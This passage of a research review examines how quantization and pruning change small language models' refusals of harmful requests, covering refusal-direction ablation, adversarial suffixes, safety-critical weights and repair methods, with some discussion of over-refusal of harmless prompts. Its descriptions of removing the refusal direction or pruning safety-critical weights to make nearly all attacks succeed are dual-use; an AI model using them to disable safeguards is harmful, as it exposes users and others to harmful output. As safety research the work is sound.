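### Refusal on edge devices

Small compressed models are common in phones, vehicles and other devices with little memory. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent six chat models 100 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They quantized each model to 8 and 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library, and separately used magnitude pruning to remove 10% or 20% of its weights.

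For each build, they report the share of prompts on which the decision to refuse changed in either direction, and the share that the original model refused but the compressed model did not. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of new refusals. The table shows refusals lost and gained out of 100 requests.

| Model | 8 bits: lost / gained | 4 bits: lost / gained | 10% pruned: lost / gained | 20% pruned: lost / gained |
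|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

Across the 24 comparisons in Li and colleagues' study, the compressed models lost 125 refusals and gained 145. No build had a statistically significant net loss on a paired test. These results do not support the study's conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Llama-3.2-1B, which they describe as severely degraded at 4 bits, refused 11 more requests than before.

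Lost refusals still matter when a compressed model also refuses requests it used to answer, because the new refusals don't undo the harmful help it gives elsewhere. But the refusal labels are uncertain. Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous", so a harmful answer with a warning could be counted as a refusal.

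The results only partly support their claim that larger models are more resistant. Llama-3.1-8B changed less than Llama-3.2-1B, but Gemma-2-2B was among the most stable of the six models, and Mistral-7B changed far more than Gemma-2-2B.

Model size may matter more at lower precision. *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested llama.cpp builds on conversations that already contained the beginning of a compliant reply. According to Kaya's summary, the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This test measures whether a model can still refuse after it has apparently started to comply, which is harder than refusing an ordinary request.

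Compressing the KV cache instead of the weights can also make larger models lose refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the cached attention keys and values of 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusal collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families, so no single bit width was safe for all of them.

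### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses more harmful requests may just have become more cautious about everything. Hasan and colleagues found that most general ability scores held up after pruning to 20% sparsity, but they did not test whether the more resistant Llama-2-chat also refused more legitimate questions. Li and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B leave the same doubt.

Kadadekar's definition of over-refusal does not settle this either. A build meets it when its quality falls by at least 5 points and its refusal rate on harmful prompts rises by at least 5, so a build could meet it without refusing any harmless prompts.

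Kaya tested harmless requests and found that refusal rates could rise or fall after 4-bit quantization. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in a similar style rose by 5.7 percentage points. Its refusal rate on XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts barely changed, so over-refusal can depend on a request's style as well as its subject. The 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the jailbreak-style harmless requests fell by 8.6 percentage points.

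In von Rad and colleagues' tests, pruning made the LLaMA model refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. Pruning therefore seems to have weakened this model's refusal in general, rather than its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | Compression | Harmful requests | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Three, all 7B | Wanda on attention layers, 10–30% | 2,250 jailbreak prompts | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
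| Kharinaev and colleagues | Four | 66 variants, with and without training | Four safety benchmarks | Judge model, checked against human labels |
| Kadadekar | Six, 1B–7B | llama.cpp formats, AWQ, GPTQ | AdvBench and jailbreaks | Keywords and two judge models |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 bits | About 2,000 replies per setting | Six judge models |
| Li and colleagues | Six, 1B–8B | 8 and 4 bits, magnitude pruning at 10–20% | 100 direct requests | Keywords |

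The studies disagree most about AWQ. Three of Kadadekar's five AWQ builds had refusal rates at least 15 points lower than the original models, with no loss of quality, while Prasad and Pal found no increase in attack success for seven of nine models. Both used 4-bit builds, so bit width cannot explain the difference. The choice of models probably explains some of it, because Kadadekar's largest loss was in a 1-billion-parameter model and Prasad and Pal's was in the model with the weakest original safety. But Kadadekar also found losses in Mistral-7B, and the possible software mismatch could still have affected the results. Running the original and AWQ versions of the same models in one program, with the same chat template, would show how much of the loss AWQ causes.

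Calibration text is a less likely explanation. It fits the pattern in Kadadekar's results, since AWQ and GPTQ need it and llama.cpp's formats do not. But AWQ and GPTQ caused similar losses in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, even though AWQ usually depends less on its calibration text. Kadadekar made only one build per model with each method. To separate the effect of the text from that of the method, researchers would need to quantize the same model several times with different texts.

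Studies of pruning disagree partly because they removed different amounts of the model. Hasan and colleagues' most resistant model lost about 7% of its blocks' weights, while von Rad and colleagues removed half of the weights in the layers they pruned. Li and colleagues removed 10% and 20%, which is closer to Hasan and colleagues' figure, but they used magnitude pruning, which ignores the inputs, and they pruned the whole model instead of only the attention layers. Light and heavy pruning can therefore have opposite effects without the studies contradicting each other.

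The choice of requests limits what a study can find. Llama-2-chat already refused 99.6% of the AdvBench requests that Hasan and colleagues placed in jailbreak prompts, so pruning could lower its refusal rate on them but barely raise it. The researchers' own tasks left more room for improvement. If a model complies with nearly every request before compression, compression can hardly lower its refusal rate. Comparing changes across models is therefore misleading unless researchers also report how often each model refused before compression.

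The scoring method can change both the size and the apparent direction of an effect. Hasan and colleagues counted attempts to comply as successful jailbreaks even when they were incomplete or incorrect. Keyword matching can err in the other direction. Kadadekar's keyword and judge results for Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build differ by 65 points, nearly as much as the largest loss attributed to quantization.

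## Why does compression change refusal?

Researchers do not yet fully understand why compression changes refusal. Chhabra and Khalili trace the loss of refusals after pruning to a change in the refusal direction, but their attack results do not fit this explanation well. For 4-bit quantization, Kaya found that the exact pattern of the rounding errors matters, not only their size. The same rounding method can make one model refuse less and another refuse more.

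### How researchers find the refusal direction

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this vector that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat template adds after the instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions, ν, from the average for harmful ones, μ:

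r = μ − ν

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. They tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best without disturbing other behaviour.

The tests use two interventions. Ablation removes the part of every activation x that lies along the direction. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

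Addition means adding r to the activations in the layer r came from. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean's projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, which ablation reduces to zero. Adding r to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean.

Arditi and colleagues ablated and added a refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

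How well ablation disables refusal can depend on the model and its system prompt. Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the weights and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B was 79.9% without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it. For Llama-2-70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%.

Later work describes refusal as involving more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differ, although safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble a model's statements that it lacks an ability. According to the overview in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. A model can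 therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

### The refusal direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili repeated the procedure on compressed versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They removed half the weights with magnitude pruning or Wanda, and calibrated Wanda on either Align, a set of refusals, or a version of Alpaca without safety-related requests. They left out magnitude pruning for Llama-3 because it damaged the model too much. They also quantized the models to 8 bits with LLM.int8() and AWQ.

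In every build, a single direction still controlled refusal. Ablating it let many more attacks succeed, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. But in most of the pruned models, the direction changed, along with the best layer and token position. In the table, cosine similarity compares each build's direction with the original's, and position −1 is the last token before the reply.

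| Build | Layer, position | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 14, −1 | 1 |
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 14, −1 | 0.996 |
| Llama-2, AWQ | 14, −1 | 0.996 |
| Llama-2, Wanda with Alpaca | 14, −5 | 0.539 |
| Llama-2, Wanda with Align | 12, −5 | 0.351 |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 12, −5 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3, original | 12, −5 | 1 |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 12, −5 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3, AWQ | 12, −5 | 0.994 |
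| Llama-3, Wanda with Alpaca | 12, −5 | 0.902 |
| Llama-3, Wanda with Align | 13, −5 | 0.732 |

They then attacked the original and pruned models with 100 AdvBench requests. Besides sending the requests directly, they drew five replies per request under altered sampling settings, with and without the chat template, and added adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens optimised to make a model comply. These are the attack success rates:

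| Build | Direct | Sampling, with template | Sampling, no template | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 16% | 0.6% | 27% | 9% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with Alpaca | 17% | 2.2% | 31.6% | 24% |
| Llama-2, Wanda with Align | 17% | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 60% | 1% | 49.6% | 35% |
| Llama-3, original | 1% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda with Alpaca | 4% | 11.2% | 12% | 13% |
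| Llama-3, Wanda with Align | 1% | 7% | 7.6% | 4% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models become less safe because their refusal direction changes, and that quantized models stay safe because theirs does not.

### Does the changed direction explain the lost refusals?

The two tables do not support a simple link between the direction and safety. Calibrating Wanda on Align moved the direction further than calibrating on Alpaca in both models, yet the Align builds had a lower attack success rate in seven of the eight comparisons and the same rate in the eighth. The Llama-2 builds made with Align and with magnitude pruning are a stronger counterexample. Their directions come from the same layer and position and are about equally far from the original's, but direct requests succeeded 17% of the time against one and 60% against the other. Llama-3 pruned with Alpaca had the direction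 that stayed closest to the original's among the pruned builds, but its attack success rate on the suffix test rose from 1% to 13%.

A more direct explanation for the Align builds is that Wanda measured its input norms on refusals, so it kept the weights that are active when the model refuses. Both the calibration and the test requests also come from AdvBench, which probably favours Align.

The cosine similarities are also hard to interpret, because most of those for pruned models compare directions from different layers or token positions. Such directions may differ even within the original model, and Chhabra and Khalili do not report by how much. If several candidate directions control refusal almost equally well, a small change to the model can alter which one the selection procedure picks and sharply lower the similarity. Llama-3 pruned with Alpaca is the only pruned model whose layer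 and position clearly stayed the same, and its similarity is 0.902. For Llama-3 pruned with Align, the paper lists an original position of −1, which conflicts with its other Llama-3 entries.

The contrast with quantization is also less informative than it looks. Chhabra and Khalili report no attack success rates for the quantized models, so the claim that these stayed safe rests on earlier studies. Rounding to 8 bits also barely changes the weights. Its squared error is less than a hundredth of that from 4-bit rounding, and pruning half the weights changes them even more than 4-bit rounding does. We would expect such a small change to leave the refusal direction in place, whatever controls refusal.

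With 100 requests, an attack success rate near 10% has a standard error of about 3 points. The increases from 16% to 60% and from 1% to 13% are too large to be noise, but a difference such as 9% versus 13% could be. Keyword matching may also have counted some incoherent replies from the magnitude-pruned model as successful attacks.

Kadadekar's probes are also evidence against the explanation, because the refusal direction hardly moved even in compressed models that refused far less often than their originals. A change in the refusal direction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model less safe.

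Refusals can disappear while the direction stays the same, because researchers compute the direction as the difference between two means. Suppose the model in the two-dimensional example refuses whenever the projection is above 4. The average harmful request has a projection of 6.4, so the model refuses it. If compression shifts every activation back by 3 along the direction, this projection falls to 3.4 and the model complies. But both means have moved by the same amount, so their difference r is unchanged and the cosine similarity is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the two means moved closer together along the same line. It would be better to measure each request's projection onto the direction.

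### AIRD

Chhabra and Khalili's repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), edits the pruned model in the layer that the original's refusal direction came from. It changes the two matrices that write to the residual stream there, the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts:

W′ = W + αrrᵀW

They set α to 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the feed-forward part. If r has length 1, this makes each matrix's output along the original direction 1–2% larger and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. The edit has the same form as the one Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusal, but with the opposite sign and a much smaller strength. It takes less than ten seconds, but it fills in some of the zeros that pruning created in those two matrices.

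AIRD lowered most attack success rates, by up to 41% in relative terms. Successful direct requests to Llama-2 pruned with Align fell from 17 to about 10, and the success rate of suffix attacks on the Alpaca build fell from 24% to about 14%. With magnitude pruning, about 48% of direct requests still succeeded, down from 60%. Other large percentage reductions reflect very small numbers. With five replies to each of 100 requests, a 40% reduction from a rate of 1% is a difference of two replies. At least one reported result is wrong, because a rate of 1% cannot fall by 18.4% with 100 requests.

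Accuracy on the five language tasks changed by at most 2 points. A stronger refusal signal could also make the repaired models refuse more harmless requests, but Chhabra and Khalili did not test this.

AIRD does not confirm their explanation either. The edit made attacks less successful without returning the refusal direction to where it was before pruning. In each model, the direction after the edit was almost identical to the one after pruning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.991. A comparison with an equally small edit along a random direction would show whether the refusal direction matters for the repair.

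### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya asked whether refusal changes because of the particular errors that 4-bit rounding makes or because refusal is sensitive to any disturbance of that size. The study uses two settings. With a forced start, the model continues from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Kaya generated that reply with a copy of the original model after removing its refusal direction. With a free start, the model receives a jailbreak prompt and writes the whole reply itself. The main builds used round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights.

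The judge model found two clear shifts:

- With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0%.
- With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0%. Only the original complied with 54 of the prompts, and only the 4-bit build did with 13.

Neither model shifted significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either. Kaya first saw the drop in Llama-3.2-3B on an earlier set of 200 prompts, then tested it on new ones. Qwen3-4B had seemed to comply 10 points more often on the first set, but on the new prompts the increase was only 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

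*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also reports opposite shifts: 4-bit quantization raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B but lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average refusal rate across all the models hardly changed.

General damage to the models does not explain Kaya's two shifts. MXFP4 lowered the likelihood of reference text more than any other working build, but it changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points. Of the three models at 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop in likelihood but the largest shift. It also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

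### Imitation rounding errors

To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya subtracted each original weight matrix W from its 4-bit version. The difference E is the real rounding error. Kaya then made several 16-bit models by changing W in other ways:

- The mirror model, W − E, has every error reversed.
- Three shuffled models have the same errors in a random order within each group of 64 weights.
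- Three Gaussian models have random noise of the same size in each row.
- Two scaled models have half and twice the real error.

As a check, Kaya also added the real error to the original weights in 16 bits. The resulting model should behave like the 4-bit build. The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Model | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
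| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The estimated shift depended on the particular error that 4-bit quantization introduced, not just on the error's size. Reversing the error, as in the mirror model, reversed the estimated shift, and a larger error produced a larger shift. The six random errors, used in the shuffled and Gaussian models, produced average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average is distinguishable from zero.

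If a small change in a model's weights has a roughly linear effect on compliance, then a compression error E changes compliance by about g · E, where g lists how strongly compliance responds to each weight. Reversing E reverses the effect, and halving E halves it. An error unrelated to g can raise or lower compliance, so the average effect over many random errors is about zero.

Reversing the error does not exactly reverse the shift. Half the difference between the 4-bit build's shift from the original and its mirror's gives the part that changes sign with the error, which is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum gives the part that stays the same, which is +1.6 and −3.3 points respectively. Up to a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift may therefore be a general response to disturbance. Neither mirror model differs significantly from the original, although each clearly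 differs from its 4-bit build.

The half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity on reference text by only about 0.5%, which a quality check would probably miss, but compliance fell by 5.8 points.

### Is rounding special?

Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific". The experiment establishes that the direction of the shift depends on which error the model receives, but not that rounding errors have a special structure that weakens refusal. Some of the random errors also caused sizeable shifts, such as −7.3 and +6.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The six random results have a standard deviation of about 2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 5 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the shifts from real rounding are roughly three and two standard deviations from the random averages. With only six draws per model, the real rounding error could be one more random draw with an unusually large effect.

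*Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows why rounding should be compared with more than one random draw of equally strong noise. In its tests of answer accuracy, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.1% after 4-bit rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% with two draws of noise, so whether rounding looked worse than noise would depend on which draw was used. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rounding did much less harm than the one draw tested (61.8% against 50.0%).

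Other quantization methods make different errors in the same weights. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points, close to the shift from plain rounding, but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged (+1.0). GPTQ shifted Llama-3.2-3B by −5.2 points. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model (−1.2 and +2.5), although it changed the judge's label on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Its larger size does not explain this, because plain rounding in groups of 32 also uses 5 bits per weight and shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points.

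One result from Llama-3.2-3B fits the linear account less well. The errors of MXFP4 and plain rounding have a cosine similarity of only 0.07, so their effects should be nearly independent, but MXFP4 shifted the model in the same direction as plain rounding and further, by −16.0 points. The shuffled errors also produced about half of the real shift on average. This may be a coincidence, or the small component that the errors share may have a large effect. Llama-3.2-3B may also tend to refuse more under some kinds of disturbance.

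Kaya's findings could help explain why studies of AWQ disagree. If each build has its own error, two AWQ builds of the same model could shift differently when they use different calibration text. But Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest shifts were far smaller than the losses of 50 points or more that Kadadekar measured in some builds.

### Does the error act through the refusal direction?

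Kaya also projected each model's activations just before it generated its next token onto the original model's refusal direction. Unlike a cosine similarity between refusal directions, this projection can detect a shift that affects all requests.

In Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, 4-bit rounding lowered the projection by 0.80, as expected for a model that complies more. The mirror model raised it by 0.13, and doubling the error lowered it by 2.16. But a Gaussian error and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.66 and 0.61 without making the model more compliant. With a free start, 4-bit rounding lowered the projection further, by 1.42, but behaviour did not shift significantly. Across 15 builds, the correlation between projection and compliance had the expected sign but was not significant.

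In Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit build raised the projection by 0.13 and the mirror lowered it by 0.13, again as expected. The correlation across 14 builds was just significant (p = 0.047). But doubling the error lowered the projection, even though that model refused most. The rounding error therefore moves activations along the refusal direction, but the size of the shift does not predict whether a build will refuse more or less.

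### Narrow and wide margins

Accounts based on decision margins concern which requests the model decides differently after compression. For refusal, the margin can be the log-probability of a refusing first token minus that of a complying one, so it is positive if the model would refuse. Compression changes the margin, and the decision flips if the margin changes sign.

Ferrara's model of biased answers, in which random noise is more likely to reverse a narrow margin than a wide one, also applies to refusal. Ferrara argues that refusals of overtly harmful requests survive quantization because safety training reinforces them directly, which gives them wide margins. This could explain why Kaya found smaller shifts on direct requests than with jailbreaks or forced starts. Without a forced start, 4-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by 2.7 points, compared with 6.2 with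 one. On SORRY-Bench, 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 on the jailbreak prompts. This explanation does not account for small models such as Llama-3.2-1B, unless their margins are much narrower.

In their study of KV cache quantization, Xu and colleagues connect margins with directions in the activations. If the model refuses when wᵀh is above a threshold θ, where h is the activation and w a fixed direction, the margin is

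m = wᵀh − θ

Random noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension then changes the margin by an amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If refusal depends on a single layer, most margins are similar, so refusals drop sharply once the noise is about as large as the margins. If it depends on several layers, the margins vary more and refusals disappear gradually as the noise grows.

Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, compared real 4-bit quantization errors with random weight noise and measured the margin of the first token. According to Kaya's summary, the noise model predicted too few decision flips, and the refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model.

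*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89–100% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the noise level. But when chat models acted as judges, more decisions sometimes flipped than the noise level predicted. For a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, the prediction was 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%.

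Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* that quantization mainly shrinks margins. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes their fit to 16 models, a margin m becomes

m′ = cm + b

with c usually below 1. Shrinkage alone flips nothing, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. It only makes decisions easier to overturn. The constant b can overturn them all in one direction. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.6, a refusal with a margin of 3 survives at 1.8, but one with a margin of 0.5 falls to −0.2 and becomes compliance. With b = +0.6, narrow decisions to comply would become refusals instead. Kaya's summary adds that the effect differs between kinds of decision, so values fitted to ordinary questions may not apply to refusal. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the idea on a small model of a different type and found a downward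 shift with added noise rather than shrinkage.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts. If compression had only added symmetric noise, it should have turned about as many refusals into compliance as the reverse, unless far more prompts were close to the boundary on one side than on the other. The actual split was 13 to 54, and Kaya's random errors produced no such imbalance on average. Distance from the boundary can therefore explain which requests were vulnerable, while the systematic shift from the specific rounding error explains why most of them changed in the same direction.

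If g · E determines the shift, researchers should be able to predict its sign before generating any replies, by multiplying the refusal margin's sensitivity to each weight by the build's error in that weight and summing the results. They could also test several AWQ builds of one model, each calibrated on different text. If the shift depends only on each build's particular error, the shifts should scatter around zero. If they all go the same way, either AWQ's errors have something in common or any disturbance to the weights tends to shift the model in that direction. Testing the model with shuffled errors would distinguish these two explanations.

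If pruning reduces refusal by changing the model's refusal direction, then among many pruned versions of one model, those whose direction has rotated most from the original, measured at the same layer and token position, should refuse least. Replacing a pruned model's activations along that direction with the original model's should also restore its refusals, while doing the same along a random direction should not.

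Kaya's controls could also be used for pruning. The error E then consists of the removed weights with their signs reversed, so the mirror model would double those weights instead of deleting them. If magnitude pruning removes weights that support refusal, the mirror model should refuse more. If the mirror model also refuses less, the model is probably just sensitive to any change that large.

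## Can safety be protected during compression?

Safety can be partly protected during compression. Researchers have preserved or restored refusals by keeping some weights at higher precision, fine-tuning the quantized model, changing what quantization optimizes, and pruning weights linked to unsafe answers. Each method worked in its own tests, but most of those tests were narrow. One study also measured over-refusal and found that its main model refused twice as many harmless requests after the treatment.

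### Weights that matter for refusal

Wei and colleagues scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. They used Wanda's score and a gradient-based score called SNIP:

I = |W × ∂L/∂W|

L measures how badly the model predicts the reply, so the score estimates how much L would change if the weight became zero.

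Refusing a request also takes general language ability, so a weight with a high safety score may not serve only refusal. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7-billion-parameter model stopped it from refusing, but also reduced its average accuracy on six language tasks from 58% to about 35%, no better than guessing. The researchers therefore looked for weights that rank in the top q% of their row for safety but outside the top p% for general use.

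For example, suppose four weights have general scores of 9, 7, 3 and 2 and safety scores of 8, 2, 7 and 1. If p and q are both 50, the first and third weights are in the top half for safety, but the first is also in the top half for general use, so only the third counts as safety-critical.

Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way made nearly all attacks succeed, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing less than 1% was enough for attacks that used altered sampling or adversarial suffixes. The 3% figure comes from SNIP scores, which worked slightly better than Wanda's in early experiments. The selected weights affected more than safety, because accuracy fell from 58% to just over 50%, a noticeable loss on tasks where guessing would score about 38%. Removing low-rank components of the matrices separated safety from general ability better. In one case, 71% of direct requests succeeded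 and accuracy stayed at 58%.

Ordinary pruning could remove such weights by accident. At 50% sparsity, Wanda calibrated on general text would remove the third and fourth weights in the example, one of which is safety-critical. But the best values of p and q in the experiments were around 5%, so a safety-critical weight only had to fall outside the top 5% for general use. Many such weights may rank in the upper half and so survive pruning at 50% sparsity. This fits Chhabra and Khalili's finding that Wanda calibrated on Alpaca hardly changed Llama-2's response to direct harmful requests, though it made suffix attacks more successful.

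Including refusals in the calibration text helped preserve safety in Chhabra and Khalili's tests. Wei and colleagues pruned the weights with the lowest safety scores. This made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly harder to attack, but it made the 13-billion-parameter model easier to attack when they used Wanda's scores. Neither study measured over-refusal. Both used AdvBench for scoring and testing, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of requests.

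### Keeping critical weights at higher precision

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* applies a similar idea to 4-bit AWQ. It measures a weight's sensitivity by the average squared gradient of the loss over 128 examples, and calculates

safety score = I_safe − β × I_gen

I_safe is the sensitivity on AdvBench, I_gen is the sensitivity on ordinary instructions, and β is 1 in the main tests. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits.

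The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests. For HEx-PHI, the researchers generated replies under 49 sampling settings and judged the most harmful-looking one.

| Model | Do-Not-Answer: original / AWQ / protected | HEx-PHI: original / AWQ / protected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.4% / 8.0% / 6.6% | 9.3% / 8.7% / 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% / 6.0% / 4.3% | 9.7% / 9.0% / 7.3% |
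| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.2% / 3.6% / 3.3% | 12.7% / 14.0% / 10.0% |

AWQ had done little damage on these tests, so there was little to repair. For Llama, the improvement over AWQ on HEx-PHI is five requests out of 300.

The largest gains were in other languages. Llama's share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 15% in the original model to 66% in the protected one in Korean, and from 32% to 89% in Arabic. These gains are hard to explain, because the method keeps most of the original weights and should at best restore the model's original behaviour. The original model had given unrelated or nonsensical replies to 58% of the Korean requests and unsafe replies to 26%. Even if every unsafe reply had become safe, about half of the increase would have to come from requests that had previously received unrelated or nonsensical replies. Something else in the test setup may have changed.

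The method also uses a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights in 16 bits and 40% in 4 bits takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the record of which weights have which precision. LLM.int8() needs about 8 bits and no safety data, and in the same study its attack success rates were within 2.3 points of the original model's on both tests. Protecting only 20% of the weights would reduce the average to 6.4 bits. For Llama, this still gave low attack success rates (4.8% and 6.7%), but accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

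The protected builds scored slightly higher than the originals on AlpacaEval, which measures general usefulness by having a judge model compare replies with those of an older model. A build that refused many ordinary requests would probably have scored worse, but AlpacaEval does not specifically test harmless requests that look harmful. The scoring data came from AdvBench and the test requests from other collections, which makes the test fairer than if both had come from AdvBench.

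### Repairing a quantized model

*Q-resafe* fine-tunes the model after quantization. It sends the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then treats the original's reply as the better one. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the original model's reply, y⁻ is the quantized model's reply, and π and π₀ are the probabilities the quantized model assigns to a reply during and before the repair. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the original's reply and less likely to give its own earlier one. Only the weights with the highest SNIP scores change, by default the top 60%, and the update is rounded to keep the model in its low-bit format.

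The clearest result came from using harmless conversations in UltraChat, a public collection, as training prompts. After 1.2 GPU-hours, the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat build fell from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. Because the prompts contained no harmful requests, this drop cannot come from training on requests like those in the test. The build's MT-Bench score rose from 6.4 to 7.1, so the repair did not reduce its usefulness in conversation.

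Updating only selected weights mainly saves time. Updating all of them gave a rate of 1.6% in 2.1 GPU-hours, while updating 20% gave 13.9% in half an hour. Ordinary DPO on two other 4-bit builds was about as effective as Q-resafe but took three to eight times as long. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from training on the original model's replies.

The 42.2% rate closely matches that of a build made with QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model as well as quantizing it, so much of the damage may have come from fine-tuning. With AQLM, which also involves fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose from 18.5% with harmless examples to 77.4% with harmful ones. Q-resafe also repaired builds exposed to harmful examples, but both those examples and the test came from AdvBench.

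For AWQ, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and kept safety-critical weights in 16 bits, as in Critical Weight Protection. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate on Llama was 29.8% for the original model, 37.1% for 4-bit AWQ and 30.6% for AWQ with protected weights. If they used the default of 60% here too, the memory overhead is the same.

Chhabra and Khalili's AIRD, an edit along the refusal direction, is a much faster repair. However, they tested it only on pruned models, and many of the attacks that succeeded before the repair still succeeded after it.

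### Changing what quantization optimizes

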